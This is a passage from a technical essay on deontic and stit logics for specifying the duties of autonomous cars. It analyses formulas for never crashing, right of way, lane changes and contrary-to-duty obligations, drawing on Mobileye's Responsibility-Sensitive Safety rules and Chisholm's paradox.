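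"If B comes, then O_A G not-crash" is a different statement. Its ought still depends on a comparison of all the histories, which gives A no such duty, so the statement is false whenever B comes.

The definition requires an optimal action to guarantee p on all its histories, including those on which q is false. Given that B does not come, A ought to overtake, but it is not true that A ought to get past the truck, because overtaking still includes the history in which A crashes.

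### What the agent does not know

A conditional duty is of little help to a driver who cannot tell whether the condition holds. Horty himself raised this problem with three puzzles about a coin, which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen retell. One player places a coin on a table and hides it. The other can bet on heads, bet on tails or decline to bet. A correct bet wins €10, a wrong one wins nothing, and declining wins €5. The coin is already on the table when the second player chooses, so the best action is to bet on heads if it lies heads up and on tails if it does not. The best action is a bet either way, so the player knows that she ought to gamble, although any bet she makes may lose.

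In the second puzzle, declining also wins €10. Declining is now the sensible choice, but the player has no duty to decline, since the winning bet is equally good. In the third puzzle, declining wins nothing, so the player knows that she ought to win but cannot know how.

Car A has the same problem at a blind bend. If B's presence or absence round the bend is already settled when A chooses, there are two possible moments of choice, which look identical to A. With the original values, at one moment A ought to stay, and at the other it ought to overtake into a lane it cannot see. If the designer instead models B as choosing at the same time as A, A has neither duty. The values and A's view of the road are the same in both models, so what A ought to do depends on how the designer models the timing.

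Ramírez Abarca and Broersen respond by separating Horty's objective ought from a subjective one. For the subjective ought, one action is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. The duty to gamble then disappears in the first puzzle, and the player ought to decline in the second. At the bend, A has no subjective duty to stay or to overtake, whichever way the designer models the timing. That removes the reckless duty, but how bad a crash would be still has no effect.

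Dominance also does not settle a well-known puzzle about miners. Ten miners are in one of two flooding shafts, and nobody knows which. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, and blocking the wrong one kills them all. If the rescuers block neither, one miner dies. Blocking neither looks like the right choice, but it does not dominate, because blocking the right shaft would save one more life.

Cignarale's *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) covers such cases with a logic in which an agent ought to take the action with the highest average value over the possibilities it cannot rule out. Blocking either shaft leaves 5 survivors on average and blocking neither leaves 9, so the rescuers ought to leave both open. If two actions tie for the highest average, the agent ought to do each of them, even if it cannot do both. In DAU, the agent would only have to ensure what both actions guarantee. Cignarale's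 logic treats all the possibilities as equally likely, so it cannot yet represent a road on which B rarely comes, and it does not cover agents that act at the same time. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) had already used probabilities to represent an agent's beliefs in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*.

### Irrelevant duties and wrong values

O_A p depends only on whether p is true throughout the optimal actions. If A ought to stay behind the truck, and staying there happens to keep its motor below 20 kilowatts, then A also ought to keep its motor below 20 kilowatts. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention energy consumption as an example and accept the result, because A cannot reach one of the best histories without staying below the limit.

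Van Berkel and Lyon define a deliberate ought, which adds the requirement that p is not inevitable. That removes A's duty to ensure that the truck is slow. The motor limit remains, because overtaking would take more power and so keeping to the limit is not inevitable.

Irrelevant duties do little harm to a designer who checks one formula at a time, but they make it harder to investigate a failure. If A violates its duty to keep the motor at or below 20 kilowatts, it has certainly taken a non-optimal action. But it has also violated countless other duties, and the logic provides no way to identify the one that explains why the action was bad.

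An error in the value function is more serious. An agent's obligations are exactly what every optimal action guarantees, so an agent that always acts optimally never violates an obligation, whatever the values are. Suppose a designer values trips by the distance covered in the first minute, and a crash while overtaking is worth 6 because A was moving fast until the impact. Overtaking is then better whether or not B comes, so A ought to overtake and violates no obligation if it hits B.

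The objection is weaker if the values that guide the agent differ from those that define its duties. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, distinguish the function that captures the agent's mission, such as getting somewhere quickly, from a second, implicit function that underlies the deontic constraint. An agent can then perform well on the first while violating duties that come from the second.

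A designer would still miss an error in the second function unless she compared the resulting obligations with the ones she wanted. In the example of distance covered, O_A G not-crash is false, so she would find the mistake if she tested for that obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote their model-checking program for such tests, though it can detect only the errors that somebody thinks to look for.

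### The case for deriving duties

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that DAU makes existing controllers easier to understand. Engineers often build a controller by giving it an objective function to minimise, and some have included ethical requirements in that function. It is then hard to tell what a particular weight in the function implies, or how behaviour would change if the weight were smaller. Since DAU derives obligations from the maximisation of utility, they propose it as a logical interpretation of such systems. A designer can then work out which obligations the values produce.

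The example of car A partly supports this. Changing one value from 5 to 5.1 removes the duty never to crash, which few people would guess from the numbers. But the interpretation is accurate only for a controller that compares actions by dominance. A controller that maximises expected value would respond strongly to a crash worth minus 1000, and DAU would give a misleading account of that controller's objective.

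Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's other main argument concerns agents that have already done something wrong. In the lane-change example, the car ought to keep to its lane. If it pulls out anyway, the values of the histories still open make it obligatory to return within two time steps. They point out that a designer using a purely temporal logic would have to write a separate rule for this. A designer using DAU still does some of that work, because she must rank returning to the lane above staying out of it. But one assignment of values then produces duties at every moment of the tree, including moments the agent should never have reached.

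### Marking actions as allowed

Van Berkel and Lyon prefer not to use numbers, noting that moral problems are often hard to quantify and that every available value function raises its own puzzles. In their logic, each agent has at least one ideal choice at every moment, and O_A p is true if p holds throughout A's ideal choices. Each choice is either wholly ideal or not ideal at all. A designer can mark "stay" as ideal, which makes O_A G not-crash true, without having to pretend that a successful overtake is worth less than waiting.

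They give a set of axioms and prove it sound and complete for these models. Soundness means that every formula one can derive is valid, or true in all the models, and completeness means that one can derive every valid formula. One axiom is that an agent can ensure whatever it ought to ensure. Another is that if an agent ought to ensure p, and every choice that guarantees p also guarantees q, then the agent ought to ensure q.

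Van Berkel and Lyon also prove that the same formulas are valid in models with numbers and dominance. The general laws of obligation are therefore the same whether a model uses numbers or marks, at least as far as this language can express them. The choice affects how a designer arrives at a particular set of duties. The result does not transfer directly to DAU, because they let a history's value change from one moment to the next, whereas in DAU each history has a single fixed value.

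They allow this because of a problem with functions that give each whole history a value of 0 or 1, such as the safety-only values above. After a crash, every open history is worth 0, so all of A's actions are optimal and A has no duty it could violate, not even a duty to call for help. No later moment can restore such a duty, because the set of open histories never grows. Van Berkel and Lyon show that when two agents have two choices each and both have a duty they could violate, no arrangement of 0s and 1s avoids the problem completely. A wider range of values can avoid it. For example, a designer can rank all crashes below all safe trips and still rank a crash after which A calls for help above one after which A flees.

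Van Berkel and Lyon left open whether their logic is decidable, meaning that some procedure can always determine whether a formula is valid. Such a procedure would let a designer test whether a list of obligations is consistent before building a model of the car. Rong and Ding proved completeness and decidability for their own logic of allowed actions, which also includes X and U. Their proof shows that if a formula is true in some model, a finite structure establishes this, so a program can search all structures up to a certain size.

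That size grows as 2 to the power 2^n, where n is proportional to the length of the formula. If n is 10, the bound is a number with 309 digits. Rong and Ding call the bound very rough and expect that other methods would reduce the running time to doubly exponential, which would still be impractical for long specifications in the worst case.

Rong and Ding's models, unlike full trees, may leave out some histories. Suppose that at each step A can either wait behind the truck or pull out. A model may contain histories in which A waits for one step, for two, and so on without limit, but not the one in which it waits forever. In that model, A inevitably pulls out at some point. A full tree must include the history of endless waiting. Different formulas are valid in the two kinds of model, and Rong and Ding leave open which kind is better for reasoning about duties.

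In this logic, an agent's actions can change what agents ought to do from the next step on, but not what they ought to do now. For example, if a buyer accepts an offer for a phone, she then ought to pay and the seller ought to hand the phone over, though neither had that duty before.

Rong and Ding acknowledge that their logic includes no account of why some actions are allowed and others are not, or of how duties persist. The marks at one step do not constrain the marks at the next. If A ought to let B pass and fails to do so, the designer has to decide separately whether A still ought to do it a moment later. In DAU, the values of whole histories connect the two moments, but a duty does not always persist from one to the next.

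## Writing an obligation never to crash

A designer must write down the duty she wants to test for, whether she marks behaviour or assigns values. "A ought never to crash" doesn't specify when the duty applies, what part A must play in avoiding the crash, or whether A bears the duty alone. Some formulas that seem to express this duty actually express one that no car can violate, and others don't express a duty at all. Below, O_A p is used in the dominance sense, meaning that every optimal action guarantees p.

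### Always, now or next

Three formulas differ in which temporal operator they use and where it stands:

- O_A G not-crash: A ought to ensure now that no crash ever happens.
- G O_A not-crash: at every moment, A ought to ensure that there is no crash at that moment.
- O_A X not-crash: A ought to ensure that there is no crash at the next step.

In the version of DAU that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use in their 2021 paper, G O_A not-crash is equivalent to G not-crash, so it means only that A never crashes and does not express a standing duty. Whether A has crashed at a moment does not depend on which history follows. Every action available at that moment therefore guarantees not-crash if A has not crashed, and none does if it has. This makes O_A not-crash true exactly when not-crash is true, whatever the values of the histories. Expressing a standing duty requires an X inside the ought, as in G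 O_A X not-crash. The paper's grammar allows X but not G in front of an ought, so a designer would have to test O_A X not-crash at each reachable state.

Looking one step ahead may not be enough. Suppose A is approaching a stopped truck and needs two steps to stop. If it brakes now, it stops in time. If it coasts, it will hit the truck two steps from now, whatever it does in between. Neither action leads to a crash at the next step, so both satisfy O_A X not-crash. If A coasts, then one step later no action guarantees X not-crash, so the duty no longer holds, and A hits the truck without ever having violated it. Under O_A G not-crash, coasting does violate the duty, because if a crash is worth 0 and every other history is worth 1, braking is the only optimal action at the start.

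But O_A G not-crash can be too strong, because it requires a present action that guarantees A will never crash. Suppose A is behind the slow truck again and can choose at every step whether to stay or overtake. Staying now still allows a history in which A overtakes a minute later and hits B, because the logic leaves A's own later choices open, just like B's. No present action guarantees G not-crash, so A has no such obligation, even though it could avoid B by staying behind the truck forever. O_A X not-crash can still be true in this model. If the history in which A stays forever has value 1 and every other history has value 0, staying is the only optimal action at each step, and it guarantees no crash at the next step.

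One solution is to keep the short horizon but replace "not-crash" with a stronger condition, "safe", that excludes any state from which A can no longer avoid the crash. In the stopped-truck example, coasting immediately violates O_A X safe. If A starts in a safe state and meets this obligation at every step, it never crashes, by the induction rule for G. The designer must still find the right condition.

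The order of O and X also matters. Suppose A ought to be in its lane at the next step, written O_A X in-lane, but it pulls out. At the next step it is out of its lane and no action can change that, so X O_A in-lane is false. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that an obligation about the next step carries over to that step if the agent acts optimally now.

### A distance from which the car can stop

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, work out such a condition for Mobileye. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules begin with five sentences of common sense, in substance these:

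1. A driver must not run into the car ahead.
2. Nobody may cut in recklessly.
3. Other drivers give the right of way, and nobody may simply take it.
4. Drivers need extra caution wherever something blocks their view.
5. Anyone able to prevent an accident has to do so, unless that would cause a different one.

For the first rule, they define a safe distance between a rear car and the car in front of it. The worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car goes on accelerating until it reacts. The rear car needs a gap of at least

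d = v·r + ½·a·r² + (v + r·a)² / 2b − w² / 2c,

or zero if this is negative. Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and r is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most c.

For example, if both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of one second, a = 2, b = 5 and c = 10, the safe distance is 20 + 1 + 48.4 − 20 = 49.4 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would vanish and the distance would rise to 69.4 metres. A larger c covers more of the ways the front car might really brake, but it also requires the rear car to keep a longer distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, because they determine what one driver may assume about another.

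When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must make a "proper response". It accelerates by no more than a during the response time, then brakes by at least b until the gap is safe again. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction. A collision can only happen after the gap becomes unsafe, and at that moment the proper response is still enough to prevent it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the same kind that there are no collisions along the lane, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. Both proofs show what happens if the car follows the rule, but neither contains an "ought", so they leave open how to write the rule as a duty.

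### Ensuring and refraining

A car in traffic usually has no action that rules out a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car surrounded by others, any of which could hit it whatever it does. They point out that every highway with more than two lanes leads to this situation, and that a car could avoid it only by staying in the parking lot. In such traffic, the formula O_A G not-crash is false, so a rule against collisions needs a different form.

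Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider two formulas for the first rule. Let "hit" mean that A hits the car ahead at some point.

- O_A not-hit: A ought to ensure that it does not hit the car ahead.
- O_A not (A deliberately sees to it that hit): A ought not to take an action that guarantees the collision when it had an alternative that did not.

They call the second a duty to refrain, though it is slightly weaker. On one account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent refrains from doing something when it is able to do it but doesn't. The formula requires only that the agent not do it.

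Suppose A is about to hit the car ahead and nothing can prevent it. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treated the first formula as a duty that A cannot meet, and preferred the second because engineers can't design a controller for an impossible duty. In 2021 they showed that the duty in the first formula lapses, since A ought to ensure only what it can ensure. Both papers define "ought" the same way, so the 2020 paper was wrong to describe the first formula as imposing an impossible duty.

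The second formula stays true when the collision is inevitable, but A cannot violate it. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9* explains that an agent does not deliberately see to something that circumstances have already settled.

A duty that lapses has the advantage of removing an objective that the controller can no longer achieve. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that a theorem-proving program in the car could keep the list of duties up to date. They add that the refraining duty might require less computation, because no program has to detect that it has lapsed. But Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, counts it as a weakness that the logic can't express duties that nobody can fulfil, since people seem able to reason about them. Lapsing also makes a crash harder to investigate, because A has no duty left to violate at the moment of impact, and an investigator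 has to go back to the last moment when the duty was in force.

More often, A cannot rule out a collision, but a collision is not inevitable. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote in 2021 that A would then violate the first formula repeatedly "in a rather trivial way". But by their definition, A does not have the duty that formula expresses, so it does not violate it. They recommend the refraining duty here and would leave a faster, lower-level controller to prevent the collision itself. However, the table shows that the refraining duty requires very little of A.

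| Situation | Duty to ensure not-hit | Duty to refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Collision inevitable | lapses | true, but A cannot violate it |
| Braking rules it out and is the only optimal action; coasting leaves it open | true; coasting violates it | true, but A cannot violate it |
| Nothing rules it out; ramming guarantees it and is not optimal | false | true; only ramming violates it |

The overtaking car at the blind bend is in a similar position to the one in the second row. Whether A crashes depends on whether B comes, so pulling out does not guarantee a crash. A duty to refrain from crashing would therefore allow A to overtake on every blind bend.

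Mobileye's proper response suggests a better formula, O_A X respond, where "respond" means that A has just acted as the rule requires. A can do this whatever the drivers around it do, so the obligation still holds in heavy traffic and lapses only if, say, A's brakes fail. Under this formula, a car violates its obligation by following too closely, even if it doesn't crash, but not by being hit from the side by another driver.

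### One car, every car or the group

Suppose A and B meet head-on on a narrow road, and each can swerve to its own left or right. They pass safely if both go right or both go left, and otherwise they crash. Neither can rule out a crash alone, so O_A G not-crash and O_B G not-crash are both false. But together they can, because the group's actions are the combinations of its members' actions, and two of the four combinations avoid the crash. If safe histories are worth more than crashes, these two are optimal, so the group ought to ensure that there is no crash.

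The group's duty not to crash doesn't specify which way either driver should go. A rule to keep right does, and if both drivers obey it, the group meets its duty. A designer can write this rule by marking "right" as each driver's only allowed action. But if every safe history is worth more than every crash, she can't derive the rule from dominance, because left is the better action for driver A whenever driver B goes left.

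Shea-Blymyer and Abbas met the same difficulty when they checked a highway controller, because avoiding collisions was a task for both cars together. Agents that derive their duties separately can also all end up worse off. Shea-Blymyer retells a game in which two people each hold two shoes that don't make a pair, and each decides how many to give the other. If neither gives any, both score 2. If each gives one, both score 3. But keeping both shoes is better whatever the other does. It scores 2, 4 or 6 when the other gives none, one or two, while giving one away scores 1, 3 or 4. An agent that derived its duties from its own score would therefore have to keep both. DAU avoids this by giving all agents the same values, which is a strong assumption about drivers.

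Mobileye's rules connect individual duties to collective safety in another way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users respond properly, no collisions occur, even where some are hidden from others. Each driver then has a separate duty about his own driving, and no single driver has to guarantee safety, which follows from everyone's compliance.

### The skidding car

Right of way shows what can go wrong when one agent's duty mentions the conduct of others. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas begin with a natural formula. A car takes the right of way if it proceeds although not everyone has yielded to it. A ought to ensure that it does not do this, which is equivalent to

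O_A (not-proceed or everyone-yields).

Now let A skid on a wet road, so that it slides into the junction on every open history. The argument has three steps:

1. Every optimal action guarantees "not-proceed or everyone-yields". This is the duty.
2. Not-proceed is false on every open history, because A is skidding.
3. Every optimal action therefore guarantees everyone-yields, so A ought to ensure that everyone yields.

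Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reject the result as unreasonable, since A has no control over the other drivers.

The argument resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Alf Ross published in 1941. If you ought to post a letter, standard deontic logic implies that you ought to post it or burn it. The same inference holds for the dominance ought, because an action that guarantees p also guarantees "p or q". The inference does little harm while posting is possible, since burning the letter still violates the duty to post it. It would cause trouble if posting became impossible and the duty to "post or burn" remained, because only burning would then satisfy that duty.

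Under dominance, once posting is impossible, "post or burn" remains a duty only if every optimal action guarantees burning. Similar reasoning applies to the skidding car. Agents choose independently, so A's action can't determine what the others choose at the same moment. Unless everyone was going to yield anyway, step 1 is false and the duty no longer holds. The inference from steps 1 and 2 to step 3 is valid, but the absurd duty does not follow from an ordinary skid.

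The formula is dangerous if a designer treats it as a requirement and adjusts her model until it holds in every state, including during a skid. She could make it hold during a skid by giving A a way to block the road, which would force the others to stop, and by assigning that action the highest value.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace the formula with one they describe as more passive: every agent ought to ensure that it never proceeds unless it has been granted the right of way, or O_A G(not-granted → not-proceed). But "if not granted, then not proceed" is logically equivalent to "granted or not-proceed". This has the same shape as before, and the three steps go through with "granted" in place of "everyone-yields". A safer formula keeps what A can't control outside the ought:

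(not-granted and A can ensure X not-proceed) → O_A X not-proceed.

The duty now concerns only A's own movement. For the skidding car the condition is false, so the formula requires nothing of it.

If every car waits for the others, nobody moves. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a duty for the drivers as a group to give somebody the right of way. This duty also needs an X or an F inside the ought, because whether somebody has the right of way now is already settled, and a duty about it would only restate the fact.

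Mobileye's rule has a different emphasis from either formula. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car is stuck in a junction with its light red while another approaches on green. The approaching car has room to stop, so the rule requires it to brake even though it has priority. In the skid case, the rule puts this duty on B and on every other driver who can still stop in time.

### Reckless and assertive lane changes

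Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write the rule on cutting in as an obligation: A ought to ensure that, always, if it makes a reckless or a non-reckless cut-in, the cut-in is not reckless. This simplifies to O_A G not-reckless, because the inner condition fails exactly when A cuts in recklessly. The 2020 version also had "on all paths" inside the ought. Whether something holds on all paths from a moment is settled at that moment, so the 2020 formula is true only if a reckless cut-in is impossible, and it can't express a duty that a car might violate. The 2021 version drops the phrase but keeps G, so it is false wherever A could still cut in recklessly later. Testing O_A X not-reckless at each state avoids both problems.

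The rule now depends entirely on the meaning of "reckless", which Mobileye's definitions supply. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both along the road and across it, and the distance that became unsafe last determines the response. Suppose A moves over while B is a safe distance behind. If the gap along the road then becomes unsafe, it does so last, and B has to brake. If B was already too close along the road, the gap across it becomes unsafe last, and A has to stop moving over.

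Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave out the fourth and fifth rules as too vague to formalize. The short statements of the rules are vague, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also define both mathematically. The fourth requires a car to allow for hidden vehicles travelling at any speed up to a reasonable limit. The fifth requires it to make an evasive manoeuvre if one would avoid the accident while respecting the car's duties towards every other car. Mobileye's web page *responsibility sensitive safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in the car's path. The car must veer into the next lane if it can do so without another collision, even if this breaks a rule about lane lines. A first attempt at a formula for the fifth rule would be "if A can ensure q, then O_A q", where q means that A avoids the accident and causes no other.

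In place of these two rules, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add their own rule about not waiting forever for a perfect gap. In 2020 they made it an obligation: if A wants to change lanes, it ought not to deliberately see to it that it waits for the right of way. They commented that assertive driving "requires" a car to force its way sometimes. In 2021 the same behaviour became a permission:

P_A (not (A deliberately sees to it that it waits) / A wants to change lanes).

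The permission is closer to Mobileye's own description, which called the overcautious reading of careful driving valid but not useful. That supports "you need not wait" rather than "you must not wait". Under the obligation, a car that made sure to wait on a quiet road would have done wrong even if it delayed nobody. The permission still lets the car choose to drive conservatively, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note.

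The obligation also conflicted with the rule on right of way. According to a proposition in the 2020 paper, a model has both duties if, among other conditions, every optimal action allows a history on which A proceeds without being granted the right of way. But by the paper's definition, such an action does not guarantee what the right-of-way duty requires, so that duty is false. The 2021 paper omits the proposition.

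Changing the obligation to a permission does not remove the conflict. Suppose A has the 2021 duty never to proceed unless granted the right of way. Every optimal action then guarantees that A waits until somebody grants it. If A could have done otherwise, A deliberately ensures waiting in every optimal action, so the permission not to deliberately ensure waiting is false. The exact formula avoids the conflict only on a technicality, because under it A does not count as waiting if A moves off in the same step in which the other driver yields.

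The designer can avoid this problem by using safe distances. Suppose A drives at 20 metres per second and B comes up behind in the next lane at 25. No gap is perfect unless A speeds up, because B would eventually reach A if it kept its speed. But with the parameters used earlier, a gap of at least 78.9 metres is safe, because it gives B time to respond. The designer can forbid A to move over when the gap is smaller and permit it otherwise, whether or not B has yielded first. She then needs a right-of-way rule that does not require B's consent.

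Permission to drive assertively can't keep traffic moving, because every car may decline to use it. A designer who wants to prevent a standstill needs an obligation, and a group duty to let some car go is less demanding than a duty on each car to push in. She also can't set a permission directly in DAU. To permit assertive driving, she has to choose values that make some assertive action optimal, and this may remove other duties.

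### Accidents between other cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that Mobileye's rules allow a car to facilitate accidents between others. For example, A might brake repeatedly, so that B behind it brakes too and C runs into B. They let p mean that such an accident happens and argue as follows:

1. If A deliberately sees to it that p, A facilitates the accident.
2. According to Mobileye, a car is responsible only for accidents between itself and others, so it is acceptable for A to refrain from refraining from p.
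3. Refraining from refraining from p is equivalent to deliberately seeing to it that p.
4. So it is acceptable for A to facilitate the accident.

Step 3 is a theorem of the logic, but the first two steps are weak. Facilitating p is far weaker than deliberately seeing to it that p, which requires the accident to happen on every history that A's action leaves open, including those on which B and C make the best choices they can. If C could have kept its distance, A has not seen to it that the accident happened, however badly A drove. The formula fits a driver who leaves the others no way to avoid the accident, but that driver has caused the accident, not merely facilitated it.

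For step 2, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas cite two remarks about computation, specifically what Mobileye calls star-shaped calculations. A car works out its proper response to each other car separately, and each response limits its acceleration. If it obeys the strictest limit, it satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that if a front car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to both accelerate for the car behind and brake for the one ahead.

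They discuss blame elsewhere but are undecided about it. In their example, a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stopped car, and the car following it hits the stopped one. The driver who swerved did not respond properly but was not involved in the collision, so they find it "not clear" whether one can blame him, which falls short of calling his conduct acceptable.

Even an explicit denial of responsibility would not be equivalent to the formula in step 2. "A refrains from refraining" describes something A does, "A is not responsible" describes a judgement about A afterwards, and "A has no duty to refrain" describes the rules. The last does yield a permission, because P_A is defined as the absence of a contrary duty. If the rules contain no duty to refrain from causing p, and if whatever they don't forbid is permitted, then A may deliberately see to it that p. This reaches the conclusion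 without double refraining, but it depends on treating five rules for avoiding collisions as a complete code of conduct, although a car also has to obey the ordinary law.

Mobileye's rules limit how hard a front car may brake, and if everyone complies there are no collisions. A smaller problem remains, which is that the rules allow A to brake repeatedly for no reason, within the limit, in front of drivers who are following too closely. If C then hits B, C is responsible under the rules and A has broken none of them. A designer could add a duty for A to leave other drivers able to avoid a crash, O_A X (C can ensure that it does not hit B). This would forbid A from taking away C's last means of avoiding a crash. It would not cover cases where C is already too close to be sure of stopping, because A's braking then only makes a crash more likely, and none of these operators can express likelihood.

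### Faults and how they show

A designer can find most of these faults by changing the model slightly and evaluating the formula again.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The ought governs a present fact or an "on all paths" formula | The result stays the same whatever values she assigns. |
| The horizon is too short | Some path leads to a crash without a violation, and the duty lapses just before impact. |
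| The duty covers A's own later choices | It is false at the start even when A is alone on the road. |
| The outcome depends on other drivers | The duty is false in traffic and becomes true when she removes the other cars. |
| A has to refrain from something that no action guarantees | The duty is true even if she makes a crash the most valuable outcome. |
| An "or" or an "if" brings in other people's conduct | When A can't do its own part, the remaining duty is about what others do. |
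| A permission conflicts with a duty | The permission becomes true only under values that make the duty false. |

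## What is owed after a violation

Car A can violate even a well-written duty, and if it violates the duty never to crash, it cannot undo the violation. The crash state is absorbing, so under the dominance ought the duty O_A G not-crash no longer holds once A crashes. Another rule, or values that rank some crashes above others, must then determine whether A should brake, stop or call for help.

The designer could let "crash" be true only at the moment of impact. G not-crash can then be true again one step later, but it now means that there is no second crash, and it still doesn't require A to call for help. She needs a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once A has violated another obligation.

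### Duties that A can meet late

Suppose that A must report any damage within an hour. If A misses the deadline it has violated the duty, but it can still report the damage afterwards, and its owner would probably want it to. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, distinguish three kinds of duty by their timing:

- A punctual duty requires something at once.
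- A maintenance duty requires something at every step until a deadline.
- An achievement duty requires something at least once before a deadline.

The duty never to crash is a maintenance duty whose deadline never comes, and the duty to report is an achievement duty.

Deadlines make violations easier to detect. F reported is a liveness property, but "reported within the hour" is a safety property, so a log of the first hour is enough to show a violation. With Anderson's violation atom V, the designer can write "on all paths, G((hour-over and not-reported) → V)", where "reported" stays true once A has reported. This formula specifies when A is at fault, but not what A should do in the second hour. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) classifies deadlines partly by whether a sanction follows a violation and whether the duty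 persists after the deadline. The designer has to settle both points for each deadline.

*Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) defines a dedicated logic for duties with deadlines. Ordinary verification tools can also handle these duties. *Collective Imperatives and Deadlines* (Gasparini, Norman and colleagues) specifies contrary-to-duty rules with deadlines in the language Maude and uses its model checker to verify LTL properties.

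### Chisholm's puzzle on the road

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about a man who ought to help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. A driving version has the same form:

1. A ought not to crash.
2. If A does not crash, it ought not to call the emergency services.
3. If A crashes, it ought to call them.
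4. A crashes.

In English these sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others. Standard deontic logic can't preserve both features. Take the reading that logicians usually start from, with O outside the "if" in rule 2 and inside it in rule 3:

1. O not-crash.
2. O(not-crash → not-call).
3. crash → O call.
4. crash.
5. O not-call, from lines 1 and 2.
6. O call, from lines 3 and 4.

Lines 5 and 6 contradict the axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Moving the obligation operator O removes the contradiction but makes at least one rule redundant.

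| Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(not-crash → not-call) | crash → O call | contradiction |
| O(not-crash → not-call) | O(crash → call) | rule 3 follows from rule 1 |
| not-crash → O not-call | crash → O call | rule 2 follows from the crash |
| not-crash → O not-call | O(crash → call) | both rules are redundant |

The second row is dangerous. O not-crash implies O(crash → q) for every q, so it implies both O(crash → call) and O(crash → drive-off). Lines 1 and 2 also still imply O not-call, so under this formalization a car that has just crashed ought not to call for help.

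The contradiction in the first row depends on two kinds of inference, each of which seems reasonable alone. Deontic detachment derives a duty from a conditional rule and another duty, as in line 5. Factual detachment derives a duty from a conditional rule and the facts, as in line 6.

In this example, the obligations apply at different times. Before the crash, A ought not to crash and ought not to call. Afterwards, only histories with a crash are still possible, and A ought to do whatever is best in those. But *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) repeats a version in which time doesn't separate the obligations. There ought to be no dogs. If there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning sign, and if there are dogs, there ought to be one. There are dogs. All of this concerns the same moment. The same would be true if A's brakes ought to work and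 A ought to show its hazard lights if and only if they don't.

DAU avoids a contradiction about the brakes only because it treats present facts as settled, which leaves no duty to have working brakes. An inspector would prefer a logic in which the brakes still ought to work and the lights also ought to be on. *The Temporal Analysis of Chisholm's Paradox* (van der Torre and Tan, 1998) combines time with preferences between outcomes.

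### Conditional obligation

A conditional obligation, O(call / crash), treats "given that" as part of the operator. As Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, explain, its models rank possible worlds by how ideal they are instead of dividing them into ideal and not ideal. For the crash, a suitable ranking from best to worst is:

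1. no crash and no call
2. no crash and a needless call
3. a crash and a call
4. a crash and no call

O(call / crash) is true if A calls in the best worlds that contain a crash. All three of Chisholm's rules are true under this ranking, and the designer could falsify any one of them by reordering the worlds while leaving the other two true. (DAU's conditional ought compares actions rather than worlds.)

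The reading in the third row of the table, "if crash, then O call", gives A the right duty after a crash. But an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so while A has not crashed, "if crash, then O drive-off" is true too. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) reject this form of conditional duty for that reason in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*. Someone checking a design wants to know what the car would owe after a crash without crashing it first. By contrast, O(drive-off / crash) is false under any ranking in which the best crash worlds are ones where A stays. A designer can get part of this benefit from the "if" form by testing it at every reachable state of a model, since some of those states are crashes.

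Exceptions cause further problems. Suppose that after a crash A ought to stay where it is, but if it is on fire it ought to move away from other cars. The formula "if crash, then O stay-put" implies that A ought to stay put even when there is a crash and a fire, which contradicts the rule about fire. Conditional obligation blocks this inference because the best worlds with a crash may contain no fire, and A may move in the best worlds with both.

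The simple form also fails when fulfilling the lesser duty means doing the forbidden act. Claßen and Delgrande give the example of a household robot that ought not to touch an antique vase, but ought to move it gently if it has to move it. Suppose the robot moves the vase. By factual detachment, it ought to move the vase gently. Moving it gently implies moving it, so in standard deontic logic the robot ought to move it, which contradicts the original duty. Timing can't separate the two duties, but a ranking can, with leaving the vase alone first, moving it gently second, and moving it roughly last. Claßen and Delgrande rank the robot's possible sequences of actions this way, and show how to compile the rules into an ordinary description of actions that existing planners can use.

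Conditional obligation gives up factual detachment. O(call / crash) and the fact of a crash do not yield O call, because O call is about the best worlds overall, and those contain no crash. This is a problem because a car needs an actual duty, not only a conditional one. The natural remedy is to condition on whatever A can no longer change. That includes a crash that has happened but not A's plan to overtake, because A can still drop the plan, and if plans counted, A could escape a duty by deciding to break it.

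### Which duties carry over

In DAU an unmet duty does not always persist, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that two plausible patterns fail:

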